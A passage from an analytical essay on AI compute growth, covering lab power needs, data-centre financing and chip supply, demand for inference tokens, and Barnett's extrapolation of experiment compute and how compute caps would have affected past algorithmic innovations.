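A limit on the power at a single site matters less for experiments than for final runs, because a lab can run separate experiments in separate data centres without fast links between them. The relevant limit is the lab's total power. OpenAI forecast that its total would rise from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 to more than 10 GW in 2027. Growth on this scale is harder in smaller countries. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts 30 GW at about 25% of Japan's generating capacity, 50% of France's and 90% of the UK's.

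### Money and chip supply

The 2030 supercomputer would need $200 billion for hardware and about $90 billion for the data centre around it. Few companies could pay for both from their own cash. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

However, companies can borrow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt funding a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. About $34.5 billion of it pays for Google's TPUs. Broadcom, which supplies them, agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses on $30 billion if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders provided the other $4.5 billion without that protection and charged 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the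 immediate limit on growth.

This is one company's experience during a boom. The largest builders of data centres now have less room than before to increase spending. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

The leading labs have also grown by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips, which can't go on indefinitely. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that spending on compute is growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI. The two companies probably used 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, they will use about 80% of the world's compute within five years. After that, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if worldwide spending on AI infrastructure more than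 doubled every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

Chip supply seems to limit a single machine less than it limits the industry as a whole. Pilz and colleagues estimate that two million chips would be between 1% and 27% of world production in 2030. Broadcom alone shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. The total computing power of its TPU shipments doubled between those quarters, and better chips account for 28% of that doubling on a log scale.

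Industry-wide shortages have come from particular parts of the production process. In 2025, the bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, but Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that TSMC's customers were still asking for more.

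### Competition from customers

Companies also need their chips to serve customers. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing roughly 10× a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4×. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's Blackwell chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second if all requests were short, and 500 million if they were very long, as they often are for AI agents. Demand was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. For short requests, supply was at least five times demand, but at these growth rates demand would close a fivefold gap in about 18 months. Epoch AI calls the estimates highly uncertain, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how large their models are.

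If only the hardware improved, serving customers could use up the whole gain. R&D took about 55% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025. If better hardware quadrupled the company's total compute over four years while R&D's share fell to 14%, R&D would have about as much compute as at the start. But customers also pay for research, and a company that diverts too much compute from research risks losing them to a rival with better models.

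### Barnett's extrapolation to 2028

If Barnett's trends continue to 2028, the median experiment will use 10^24 FLOP on hardware capable of 10^6 TFLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s. At peak throughput, that hardware could do the arithmetic in 12 days, which is within the usual range for past experiments, so the two figures are consistent. At one-third utilisation and $2 per H100-hour, the experiment would take five weeks and cost about $1.7 million. A frontier lab could easily afford that, but most university groups couldn't.

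The confidence intervals around his growth rates allow very different outcomes. The midpoint of his FLOP data is early 2022, so an error in the growth rate has six years to compound before 2028. For capacity, it has more than seven. This table starts from the middle of each dataset and applies the low and high ends of his 95% intervals up to the start of 2028:

| | Low | Barnett's figure | High |
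|---|---|---|---|
| Total FLOP | 1.5 × 10^23 | 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 |
| Hardware capacity (TFLOP/s) | 50,000 | 1 million | 5.5 million |
| Equivalent number of H100s | 50 | 1,000 | 5,600 |

The high figure is about 35 times the low one for FLOP and more than 100 times for capacity. Both ranges depend on growth continuing at a constant rate, although the newest capacity figure dates from November 2023.

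This range is too wide to rule out growth from hardware alone. The eight innovations from 2024 used a median of 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. If spending per innovation then stayed flat and price-performance improved by 1.3× to 1.49× a year, the median would reach 3–5 × 10^23 FLOP by the start of 2028. That is a third to a half of Barnett's figure and well inside the range.

### Compute used and compute required

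These trends describe how much compute researchers used, which may be more than they needed. A team with 1,000 chips has little reason to find out whether 100 would have been enough.

Barnett asked how many of the 36 innovations he studied could have been developed under a legal cap on compute. A FLOP cap would limit the operations an organisation could use in a given period, such as 10^21 FLOP a month, while a hardware cap would limit the chips it could own and use. For each possible cap, he counted the innovations whose original experiments stayed below it. A cap at GPT-2's training compute or at eight H100s would have excluded only about half of the innovations, so he concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

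But that half is an average over a decade in which experiments grew enormously. A cap of 2 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly GPT-2's training compute, would have affected the early and late innovations very differently:

| Published | Innovations | Excluded by the cap | Share excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2021 | 15 | 2 | 13% |
| 2022–2023 | 13 | 5 | 38% |
| 2024 | 8 | 8 | 100% |

FLOP caps and hardware caps also exclude different research. The nine innovations with negligible FLOP would pass any FLOP cap, but six of them used more hardware than eight H100s provide, one of them only slightly more. Only 13 of the 36 innovations stayed within both caps. This count assumes that SentencePiece, which has no capacity figure, needed little hardware.

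Barnett's count may overstate the effect of a cap, because researchers would adapt. He expects them to use smaller models, stop unpromising runs sooner and run their hardware for longer. Eight H100s at one-third utilisation can do 8.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, and 28 of the 36 innovations each used less than that. Researchers might also turn to ideas that need less compute to develop.

The count may also understate the effect, because it leaves out failed runs and follow-up experiments, which would use up part of a capped budget. A cap could have prevented some of the earlier research behind an innovation, even if the original paper's experiments stayed below the limit.

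So Barnett's analysis doesn't establish that research needs ever larger experiments. The 2024 innovations may have used so much compute because the ideas that work at small scale were running out, or because their developers had large clusters available. The second explanation is plausible because seven of the eight came from Meta and DeepSeek, the developers of the models he studied. Experiments on useful ideas from the same year also used very different amounts of compute. DeepSeek-V3 uses both multi-token prediction and a new method for balancing work inside the model, but the original experiments on multi-token prediction used 140 times as much compute as those on the balancing method.

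Researchers on a fixed budget would also get more out of each FLOP as algorithms improved. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, which is an 81-fold gain over four years. Combined with better price-performance, this would let researchers train a model that would cost 230 to 400 times their budget to train today. But this assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate even if experiments grew more slowly. Progress could slow if new algorithms require larger experiments.
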